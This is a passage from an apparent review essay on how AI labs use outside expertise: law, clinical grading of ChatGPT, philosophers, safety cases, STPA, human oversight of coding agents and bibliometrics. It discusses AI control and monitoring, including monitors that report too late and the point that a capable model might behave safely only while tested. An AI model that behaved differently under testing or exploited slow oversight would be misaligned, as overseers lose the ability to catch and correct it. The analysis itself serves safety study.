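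Laboratories have taken up little of this work so far. In 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, its counterpart to Claude's constitution, required models to comply with applicable laws, and Claude's original constitution directed it to avoid responses associated with illegal activity. These instructions leave out most of what a lawyer would want to know. For instance, Kolt and colleagues point out that someone must decide whether an agent should follow the law of the place where its user lives, where its servers are or where its developer is based. They conclude that current systems are not generally designed to comply with the law.

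Anthropic's revised constitution no longer includes the legal texts that the first version drew on. Anthropic still uses the legal term "constitution", but Lawfare notes that the company means it in the sense of "what constitutes Claude".

Lawyers are still organising. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related subjects met for three days in August 2025. Legislation may be their best way into the laboratories. California and New York now have laws on advanced AI that refer to models doing things that would be crimes if a human did them, such as extortion or theft. Human factors specialists gained jobs in the medical device industry after a regulator began to require their work, and lawyers could benefit in the same way.

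### What clinicians graded at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped over the previous few months. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote model answers or advised on the general approach, and others rated responses for safety.

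OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new version of GPT-5 and earlier models. In the hardest conversations, they found that the new version gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also had an automated grader score the responses against the company's written guides.

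| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesirable responses since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Share that met OpenAI's standard, August version of GPT-5 | Share that met it, October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. The announcement does not report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. At 74% agreement, kappa would be about 0.5 if half of the responses were poor and about 0.2 if a fifth were. Professionals will inevitably disagree about some difficult cases, but this limits how precisely anyone can measure a model's improvement.

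OpenAI's headline claim was that poor responses in real conversations had fallen by an estimated 65% to 80%. That figure again measures how well the model followed the company's guides. If a guide is wrong about what helps a frightened person, a model that follows it perfectly will still get an excellent score. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they are partly independent of the guides. But they compare GPT-5 with an older model that differed in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the work with clinicians.

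These figures all measure what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. A model could recommend a crisis line in every dangerous conversation without anyone calling, and only research on users would reveal that.

OpenAI also had other reasons to act, including lawsuits over users' mental health. It has said that it will keep improving ChatGPT's training whatever happens in court. The lawsuits don't make the work insincere, since anaesthetists also took safety more seriously when their malpractice premiums rose.

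Some of the changes may last. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It also revised the Model Spec to say that models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming delusions. In a later update on recognising danger that builds up gradually, OpenAI says it has worked with mental health and safety experts for more than two years.

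### Are the experts there for show?

A company that hires a philosopher gets good publicity for one salary. The Week reports growing suspicion about the companies' motives, and one reader of the Daily Nous list worried that philosophers merely make the product easier for the public to accept. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, argues that the number of people working on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A few people can still have a large influence if they write the document that everyone else uses to train models, but they can't check all of its effects.

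The charge that AI companies want outside experts only for their names is weakest against Anthropic's philosophers. Anthropic built its training data around their text and published experiments that could have shown the text to be useless. It would not have needed to do either if it wanted only their names. The charge is stronger against companies that cite large numbers of advisers without saying what they advised or whether the company listened.

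Askell and Carlsmith have influence at Anthropic, but nothing in the published record shows that either could stop the release of a model that failed to live up to the constitution. Kaplan and other senior staff also helped write the document, and Anthropic can rewrite it. In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane says that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it". He also points out that the questions are no longer merely academic, since Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. That refusal shows that the company will act on a principle even to its own disadvantage, but not that its philosophers made the decision.

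On the four-degree scale, Anthropic's philosophers are embedded. They come close to shared authority because they help define good behaviour, but they have no known right to reject a result. DeepMind's philosophers also hold posts, though there is less evidence of what they decide. Each laboratory has so far mostly borrowed from law when specifying how a model should behave, whatever its lawyers do elsewhere in the business. Aviation went further in the 1970s, when a lawyer helped design its reporting system and later ran it.

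Clinicians have a service role at OpenAI. The company chose the areas of concern and wrote the definitions, then asked outside experts to review them. This may be enough for judging whether a reply to a suicidal person is safe, which clinicians are well qualified to do. But OpenAI began from the belief that ChatGPT "can provide a supportive space" for people in distress. A clinician might reasonably doubt that, or think it true only for some patients, and none of the tasks OpenAI lists would have let the clinician act on that doubt.

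## What has alignment research taken from safety engineering and human factors?

Alignment researchers have mostly taken up safety engineering by reading about its methods and trying them themselves, whereas Anthropic hired philosophers and OpenAI consulted clinicians. The method they have adopted most widely is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

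### From test results to a claim of safety

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars and medical systems. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, and its evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking exercises. To establish the claim, the developer also has to argue that a model capable of helping with a real attack would have passed the exercises, and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. A reviewer can challenge either step, for instance by pointing out that the testers gave the model an hour, while a criminal could let it run for a week.

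*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls this an "inability" argument, because developers claim that the model is unable to do harm. In a "control" argument, they claim that the model could do harm but safeguards will prevent it, and in a "trustworthiness" argument, they claim that the model won't try. As models improve, developers will have to rely more on the last two arguments, which are harder to support with tests because a model that could do harm might not do it while being tested. The paper applies Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, to work out how much doubt remains after considering all the evidence.

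Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and UK AISI made them a research programme in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for borrowing the term and the basic idea without the method. Feakins and Habli work at the University of York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, and Morgan works at the university's law school.

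Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers start when the model is finished and ask whether it is safe to release. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case with the first design decisions and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because its designers made careful choices throughout, and test flights are only one way of checking those choices. For a language model, comparable choices include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read. They also found simpler faults. For example, one published template attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

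The top-level claim in their own example is that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. Beneath it are two dangers: that the model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and that it only appears to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer lists what it did during training, at release and afterwards. It might remove some weapons research from the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and then add further safeguards. Someone with the authority to do so must then formally accept the remaining risk. The example cites published research but does not describe a real model, so it illustrates how to set out such a case but is not evidence that any developer could complete one.

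*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why traditional safety cases fit AI badly. A traditional safety case relies on engineers having specified what the system does and being able to list the ways it might fail. Developers of language models discover what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed right answers to test it against, so they compare it with people whose own judgement nobody has certified. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice, so the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

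These positions overlap considerably. Lee and colleagues want developers to keep updating the safety case, which is much of what the York group is asking for. Feakins and colleagues concede that mathematical proof and many quantitative methods will be hard to apply to systems this complex. The reply rules out demanding a complete list of failures at the outset, but it gives no reason to leave training out of the safety case, because developers choose the training data whether or not they can predict the result. When a model has an unexpected ability, a record of those choices is one of the few places to look for the cause.

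### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

The reply is weaker against system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines give commands and rely on feedback to know what is happening, so the analysis doesn't start from a list of parts that might break. In this view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, as when the controller and the crew of Flight 514 each relied on the other to keep the aircraft clear of the ground.

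Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They diagram who commands what and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

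An AI agent at a company might write changes to the company's website and deploy them when an engineer clicks "approve". The loss to prevent is strangers reading customers' private records, which could happen if the code that checks who is logged in stopped working. The engineer can approve a change, reject it or stop the agent. The engineer's feedback is the new code, the agent's summary of it and a green tick from the automated tests.

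One unsafe action is approving a change that breaks the login check. The engineer might do so because the tests confirmed that customers could get in, and nobody had written a test of whether strangers could. The missing feedback is the result of a test, not written by the agent, that tries to open a customer's record as a stranger. The engineer needs to see that result before approving. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an agent made by the coding company Lovable wrote a check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the fault went out unnoticed in more than 170 apps.

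Another unsafe action is stopping the agent too late. Suppose a second AI system reviews the agent's activity after the agent has finished and reports anything suspicious half an hour later. The engineer presses "stop" as soon as the report arrives, but the faulty code is already live. To prevent this, the company could hold every deployment until the review is complete. It could also have the website alert the engineer whenever one account opens another customer's records, which would catch some of the faults the reviewing system misses.

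In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a coding agent in much more detail, using an imaginary AI company based on what real companies have published. They too found that a safety team could stop the agent too late, either because a warning was slow to reach the team or because the team's own procedures were slow. The half-hour delay in the example above comes from their description of current monitoring.

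They added two related methods. The first is a search for dangers that build up through ordinary work. It suggested that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code will tend to check whether the two match, and may not check whether the code is right. It also suggested that as agents write more of the code and the tests, their habitual mistakes become the standard for judging new work. The second method is a search for gaps in companies' published safety frameworks. These frameworks identify who can put a model into internal use before its audit is finished but not who can cut that use back, though a company may well have such a person without having said so.

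Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a real company, so they can't say how often the dangers they describe occur, and they deliberately did not rank them. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different problems.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues used STPA to write prompts that help people find ways they could lose control of an AI system. They say that their framework does not address alignment itself, and that nobody yet knows whether it would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. STPA can help a company find out whether its stop button would work in time, but it can't establish whether a model pursues what its developers intended.

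Safety engineers seem to have had little part in either study. Carlucci's team came from Oxford, the non-profit SaferAI and independent research, and worked through a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. Barrett's team came from an AI governance taskforce and included a physicist. None of the affiliations is a safety engineering group, though affiliations don't show what people trained in. Barrett's team thanks John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, for letting them use some diagrams. On the scale used here, both studies count as borrowing, but they borrowed more carefully than usual because both teams followed the method's steps and explained where it stopped working.

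Researchers have also begun using language models for some of the analysts' work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at working through the checklist of unsafe commands. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) then applied STPA to AI tools of this kind and found new dangers, such as a tool emailing its report before errors in it were resolved.

### Why people miss a reliable machine's mistakes

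In the website example, the engineer could also have found the fault by reading the code, but human factors researchers have good reasons to expect that the engineer often won't. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of these reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and cockpits. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails.

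The supervisor gets worse at both tasks. Skills fade without practice, so after years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may be a beginner again when it breaks down, which is also when the job is hardest. Knowledge of the current situation fades too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

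Norman Mackworth, a member of Bartlett's group at Cambridge, had shown in vigilance experiments that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are".

Bainbridge's other prediction, that operators will not effectively monitor a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time, fits someone approving an agent's actions much better than the half-hour limit does. The limit doesn't apply directly because the agent interrupts them with each request. The failure to monitor is understandable. If an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions and a proper check takes a minute, a supervisor spends nearly 17 hours checking per mistake. If the agent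 improves to one in 10,000, that becomes about four working weeks. Each improvement makes careful checking seem more wasteful, even though the remaining mistakes may be just as harmful as before.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this reasoning to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals could teach a model that its mistakes were acceptable, since companies often train models on human feedback. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on declining skills comes from activities other than oversight, such as writing essays with AI.

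### What happens when people supervise agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested part of the prediction in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a hidden fault and the checks passed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

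| Tasks with a hidden fault | Participant fixed it |
|---|---|
| All | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round of three tasks | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing the first round's results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Straight after a task with an obvious fault | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After an obvious fault and then one correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

People who missed a fault were usually confident in their finished code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. The time people spent was a much better sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

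The last two rows suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful, and that a single success is enough to undo this effect. But the bottom row comes from only six people, and two more successes would have tripled the figure. The evidence for improvement in the second round is stronger. Seeing what they had missed may have helped participants, but practice may have too, and the experiment can't separate the two.

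Programming skill also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is a problem for companies that expect people to learn to supervise agents through practice. If reviewers need skills they gained by writing code, and agents now write most of the code, the next generation may be worse at reviewing. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants, which she thought relied on the skills of former manual operators.

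The agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks, so the experiment did not test how people handle rare errors. Participants also hadn't worked with the agent for months and come to rely on it. Both differences probably made them more suspicious than an engineer would be with a good agent at work, so the true rate of missed faults could be higher. But participants had no stake in the code, and an engineer who has to live with the consequences might check more carefully.

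Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously" because people can miss hidden faults. Designers can try to make an agent's mistakes more visible, but this is difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, which a company would have missed if it had measured only speed and user satisfaction.

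Aviation partly addresses this with flight simulators, where instructors routinely introduce faults so that pilots keep practising diagnosis as well as flying. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that applies Bainbridge's ideas to AI, cites this practice. An AI company could give its reviewers training sessions with planted errors and tell them afterwards what they missed. Bainbridge warned against making the system in actual use fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it.

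Companies could also start counting the supervision of agents as work and leave enough time for it, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends. Most of the software developers in that study found supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload fell. Only 20% logged or audited what the agents had done, so most teams would struggle to discover what their reviewers had missed.

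### Organisations that rarely fail

Organisations decide how many requests an engineer has to approve and what happens to someone who holds up a release. In the 1980s, researchers began studying how some organisations do hazardous work for years with few accidents, starting with aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations. These are known as high-reliability organisations. Kathleen Sutcliffe, who co-wrote *Still Not Safe*, helped develop this research. In her account, these organisations treat small failures as warnings and distrust simple explanations, and their managers stay in touch with front-line work. They practise recovering from surprises, and in a crisis they let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

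These studies mostly looked at organisations that were already safe, so it's hard to tell whether the habits caused their good safety records. Organisations with frequent accidents might have had the same habits. Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which Gaba applied to anaesthesia, also implies that good habits can't prevent every accident.

This research has had less visible influence on work on advanced AI than safety cases or STPA. The closest thing to an application in 2025 and 2026 is a US National Academies workshop on the human and organisational side of AI risk, held in four sessions in June and July 2024, with proceedings published in 2025. The academies' boards on human-systems integration and computer science were both involved, and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft spoke.

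Several speakers in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) raise the same concerns as high-reliability researchers. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School says that people keep quiet about dangers when they fear looking incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, points out that rewarding workers for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. She also describes a call centre that automated its easy calls, leaving staff with only difficult ones, which made them more anxious. Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation, suggests adapting safety practices from the nuclear industry. David Bates, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, fears that people will supervise AI less closely as it becomes more accurate, which repeats Bainbridge's prediction.

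In another workshop session, *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (National Academies, 2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind said that AI evaluations mostly examine models in isolation, and recommended a broader approach like that of aerospace safety engineers. The workshop offered informed opinions and examples, and covered hiring software and driverless cars as well as language models. Human factors specialists and AI developers joined the same discussions, but the workshop gave neither group any say over the other's work.

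A proper high-reliability study would require a researcher to spend months inside an AI company, watching what reviewers do when requests pile up and what happens when one of them objects. Carlucci and colleagues concluded that their own analysis would also need inside access, because only the companies have the records that would show whether safeguards are weakening over time.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, sets out 165 requirements for AI assistants in cockpits and control towers. They range from the design of the equipment to whether the organisation is ready to use it, and development teams have applied them to three prototypes. New cockpits in Europe already have to meet some human factors requirements, so specialists did not have to persuade anyone that such requirements should exist. But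 the list covers more specialised kinds of AI and leaves out the large language models behind today's coding agents.

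## What do publication records show about integration?

Most of the evidence so far comes from particular laboratories, hospitals and agencies. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations, can cover thousands of papers. It can show whether what happened in one anaesthesia department or AI company also happened across the field, as long as it shows up in publications.

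### What the records can detect

Suppose three machine learning researchers and a psychologist publish a paper on how people judge a chatbot's answers. An analyst can combine the author lists from many papers like this into a co-authorship network, in which each author is a point and a line joins two people who have written a paper together. A line is good evidence that two people worked together, but it doesn't show who framed the question or whether the psychologist could have rejected the result.

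The analyst also has to know that the fourth author is a psychologist, and usually infers this from the department or employer printed under the name. If the psychologist leaves a university for OpenAI, the next paper will list "OpenAI", and the data won't distinguish the psychologist from any other employee. Counts based on affiliation are therefore likely to miss outsiders once the field's own organizations employ them.

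A paper's references show the earlier work its authors chose to mention, so they can reveal borrowing from another discipline even when nobody from that discipline took part. But people cite work to praise it, to dispute it or to satisfy a reviewer, and authors can cite psychologists they have never met. Keywords, titles and abstracts show what a paper is about, so they can reveal that a field has turned from lawsuits to teamwork, but not whether surgeons or psychologists are writing about it.

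These records don't show who can refuse a result. A citation database would not show, for example, that the Wright Field psychologists failed to change the altimeter.

One common measure of how widely a paper draws on other fields is the Rao-Stirling diversity index. For each pair of fields in the reference list, the analyst multiplies the two fields' shares of the references by the distance between the fields, then adds up the results:

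*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance, from 0 for identical fields to 1 for fields with nothing in common. Analysts usually estimate the distance from how differently the two fields cite. If 80% of a paper's references are to machine learning and 20% to psychology, there is only one pair, so the index is 0.8 × 0.2 × *d*, or 0.16*d*. With a distance of 0.9 it comes to 0.144. A paper that took its other 20% from statistics, at a distance of 0.2, would score only 0.032. (Some analysts count every pair twice, once in each order, which doubles all the scores.)

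The index measures how varied a paper's references are, but not how the paper uses them. The first paper would score 0.144 whether psychology had shaped its whole experiment or every psychology reference were just the source of a standard formula.

### Medicine after 1999

In the five years before the Institute of Medicine's report on medical error, 59 of every 100,000 articles in MEDLINE, an index of medical journals, were mainly about patient safety or medical errors. In the five years after the report, the figure was 164. Over roughly the same period, patient safety's share of US federal biomedical research awards rose from 5 to 141 per 100,000. The number of awards jumped in the 2001 fiscal year, when new federal money arrived.

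Reports of original research grew more slowly, from 24 to 41 per 100,000 articles. Their share of the writing on patient safety fell from about 41% to 25%. The rest included editorials, letters, reviews and news. Part of the difference arises because an editorial takes a week to write, while a study may take years.

The leading subject also changed, from malpractice to organisational culture. After the report, malpractice fell from 6% of the articles to 2%, while organisational culture rose from 1% to 5%. People still wrote about malpractice at about the same rate, between three and four articles per 100,000, but its share fell because the total rate nearly tripled as many others began writing about other subjects.

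Sociologists and organisational psychologists have long studied organisational culture, but a subject heading doesn't show whether any of them wrote these articles. The dates also don't prove that the report caused the growth. The rate of patient safety articles was already rising by 3% a quarter before 1999, and Britain published its own influential report in June 2000.

A longer record shows a similar pattern. *Leveraging Patient Safety Research* (Liang, Miao and colleagues, 2019) examined American grants from 1995 to 2014 and the papers they produced. In 1999 the frequent topics included malpractice law and risk management, and by 2009 safety management was by far the most frequent. Electronic health records and user interface design had also become popular, which fits the government's 2004 decision to earmark most of the money for information technology. Interface design is a human factors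 subject, so part of that discipline's work may have entered medicine labeled as computing, where a search for "human factors" would miss it.

Liang and colleagues also estimate that papers followed grants by three years. They chose that delay because it had the highest score on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure of how well a statistical model fits. Statisticians usually define the measure so that the lowest score is best, and by that definition the best published score would be for a delay of one year.

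### Did the outsiders fade?

These counts show that medical publications on safety increased, but not whose ideas they used. St.Pierre, Grawe and colleagues (2022), in *20 years after To Err Is Human*, analysed 20,494 documents that cited the 1999 report over the next two decades. They concluded that the report had narrowed the discussion by favouring the psychologist James Reason's framework over others that were equally valid. They also found surprisingly little research on incident reporting or the systems approach, although the report had called for both. These findings broadly agree with Wears and Sutcliffe's thesis that medicine displaced the safety scientists.

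Four members of the same team then studied anaesthesia more closely, a field that had embedded some human factors specialists in the 1990s. Neuhaus and colleagues found 1,036 anaesthesia publications that cited the report, and concluded that collaboration with outside safety researchers had gradually declined. They also counted how often these publications cited the leading authors in each five-year period. Total references rose from 4,741 in the first period to 11,211 in the last, so an author's share of references is more informative than the number of times they were cited.

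| Author | Training | Share of references, 2000–2004 | Share, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Reason | Psychology | 1.08% | 0.38% |
| Robert Helmreich | Psychology | 0.55% | 0.42% |
| Rhona Flin | Psychology | 0.42% | 0.78% |
| Charles Vincent | Psychology | 0.30% | 0.54% |
| All four psychologists | | 2.34% | 2.12% |
| Jeffrey Cooper | Engineering | 1.65% | 0.76% |
| David Gaba | Medicine | 3.04% | 1.22% |
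| Lucian Leape | Medicine | 2.05% | 0.69% |

Reason's share fell by almost two-thirds, but the shares of Gaba and Leape, both doctors, fell about as much, so his decline probably doesn't reflect his being an outsider. Well-known early works tend to receive a smaller share of citations as a literature grows and authors have more to choose from. The share of Flin, who studies teamwork and other "non-technical" skills, nearly doubled, and the four psychologists' combined share fell very little. Neuhaus and colleagues call Reason the most cited safety scholar in their collection, but by their count he received 229 citations over the twenty years and Flin received 265.

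So anaesthetists kept reading psychologists, but they seem to have moved from a theory of why errors happen to work on teachable skills. This fits the growing interest in teams and education over the same years.

The result depends on who counts as an outsider. If Cooper, an engineer who worked in an anaesthesia department, is counted with the four psychologists, the group's combined share falls from 3.99% to 2.88%. It is hard to say which grouping is right, because someone a field has thoroughly absorbed is no longer clearly an outsider.

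Citations also can't show collaboration, since an anaesthetist can cite Flin in every paper without ever working with a psychologist. Neuhaus and colleagues tabulated authors' countries and institutions but not their disciplines, so their data can't show whether joint work declined. They draw on historical accounts, including Wears and Sutcliffe's, for the claim that it did. Their keyword map gives the claim some support, since "human factors" and "non-technical skills" dropped off the map after 2012. But Flin's share of citations held up in the same years, so the loss of those keywords doesn't mean people had lost interest in the subject.

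Both studies also exclude publications that don't cite the 1999 report, so a group of engineers and anaesthetists who worked together for twenty years without citing it would not appear in either.

### What AI researchers cite from psychology

Citations of psychology in artificial intelligence papers peaked in the mid-1960s and then declined until about 1990. Language models have revived interest in psychology. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,962 papers on language models, nearly all from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that about a quarter (1,006) cited at least one work of psychology.

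The two works they cited most, by Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen, both give formulas for how much raters agree beyond chance. Cohen's formula is the kappa statistic, which the Harvard study of hospital injuries used to compare its reviewers. Charles Spearman's paper on correlation and Rensis Likert's on attitude scales are also in the top ten, so four of the ten describe measurement tools.

A routine citation raises a paper's Rao-Stirling score as much as one that changed the design of the experiment. For example, a researcher might pay three people to label a thousand chatbot answers, calculate how well they agree, and cite Fleiss. The researcher has borrowed a method from psychology, which is fine and doesn't require a psychologist.

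Other citations make deeper use of psychology. Three of the top ten concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, and researchers have built tests of whether language models have it. But psychologists who advised Jiang and colleagues listed well-known theories that language-model researchers had hardly used, such as cognitive dissonance, which concerns how people deal with conflicting beliefs. Jiang and colleagues also warn that AI researchers may misapply what they borrow, for example by treating variety in a model's output as if it were human creativity. *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (2026), which covers six branches of psychology, also describes gaps in how AI researchers apply them.

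Citations of psychology grew quickly from mid-2023 and more slowly by late 2024. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language-model research may have absorbed the core of psychology by then. It is at least as likely that researchers had settled on a few familiar works, a habit their paper criticises.

These figures are only a rough guide to alignment research. The sample includes papers on translation and on making models cheaper to run, and it leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where psychologists often publish.

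### The division between AI safety and AI ethics

The largest study of co-authorship in this area, Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), examines how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers. This is a different boundary from the one discussed in the preceding sections. Roytburg and Miller treat both fields as parts of alignment, using the word more broadly than those sections do.

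In their account, AI safety grew out of philosophers' arguments that a very capable AI system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from exploiting flaws in how its developers score it. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance, and ask who is accountable for them.

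Suppose a company uses a language model to shortlist job applicants. An ethics researcher would check whether it turns down qualified women more often than qualified men, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. A safety researcher would ask whether the model has learned to find good employees or only to produce shortlists that managers approve, and whether a more capable model could conceal the difference. Both would want to see how the model reaches its decisions and to make sure a person can overrule it.

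Ethics researchers object that safety research is a distraction. They argue that speculation about unlikely disasters diverts limited money, talent and attention from people AI is harming now, many of them already disadvantaged, and delays their fair treatment. People who prioritize catastrophic risk reply that even an improbable catastrophe would justify a large effort.

The objection is strong only to the extent that the two kinds of research compete for resources. If a foundation would otherwise have funded research on discrimination, its grant for work on catastrophic risk takes money from that research. If its donors gave only because they feared a catastrophe, ethics research has lost no funding, although it may still lose the attention of journalists and legislators. The co-authorship data don't cover funding, so they can't show which is the case.

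Safety researchers, in turn, complain that ethics research often ends in recommendations nobody can carry out. An engineer who hears that a model should be "just" or "inclusive" still doesn't know what to change in its training. The criticism is fair when applied to general appeals, but weaker when applied to the whole field, which has also produced mathematical definitions of fairness and methods for auditing systems. Safety researchers have the same difficulty, since "human values" is no easier to program than "justice". Sometimes the right remedy is a law or a decision not to use the system, neither of which requires changing the model.

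Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reject the idea that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They argue that this view drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and leads people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers and sorted them into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as training examples with the wrong labels. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed threats to human existence.

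Their choice of papers helped produce this result. They searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for terms such as "machine learning" together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of research on noisy data. They left out the online forums where people worried about extinction often publish, and included only a few influential preprints (papers posted before peer review). The search also ended in November 2023. The review shows that a great deal of AI safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show how the people who call themselves alignment researchers divide their time.

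### How separate are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and the rest matched both. Roytburg and Miller labelled each author according to that author's papers.

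Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves. It is calculated as the share of ties that join two members of the same group, which means little unless it is compared with the share expected if people chose partners at random. If 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to the other, random choice would produce 36% of ties within the larger group (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% within the smaller one (0.4 × 0.4). So 52% of ties would be within groups even if no one preferred their own group.

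Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1%. Random mixing would give about 51%, because the two groups were of similar size. The difference was statistically significant when they compared the real network with randomised versions.

Some of it, however, comes from how they labelled people. The labels depend on each person's papers, so a joint safety paper moves both co-authors towards the "safety" label. Someone with only safety papers could not have co-written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, because the joint paper would count for both. The 17% of ties that cross the divide must therefore involve people whose work is at least partly mixed. Randomly shuffling the labels removes this built-in similarity, so the real network looks more divided by comparison. Labels based on each author's degree, or on papers other than the shared one, would give a fairer test.

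Of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, 51% had a mixed record and so fit neither label, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities. The mixing may be shallow, though. The safety terms include "AI transparency" and the ethics terms include "transparency", so using the phrase "AI transparency" once in an abstract could be enough to make a paper mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two authors, where each step leads from a person to a co-author. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6% for pairs within safety and only 15.0% for pairs within ethics. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random ethics researcher.

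About 18.6% of all pairs of single-field authors could reach each other, well below the 21.5% found with shuffled labels. Shuffling gives some of the labels to mixed authors, who probably have more co-authors, which would explain why the shuffled figure is so high. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to have little to do with crossing between fields. Pairs from different fields reached each other within seven steps almost as often as pairs from the same field.

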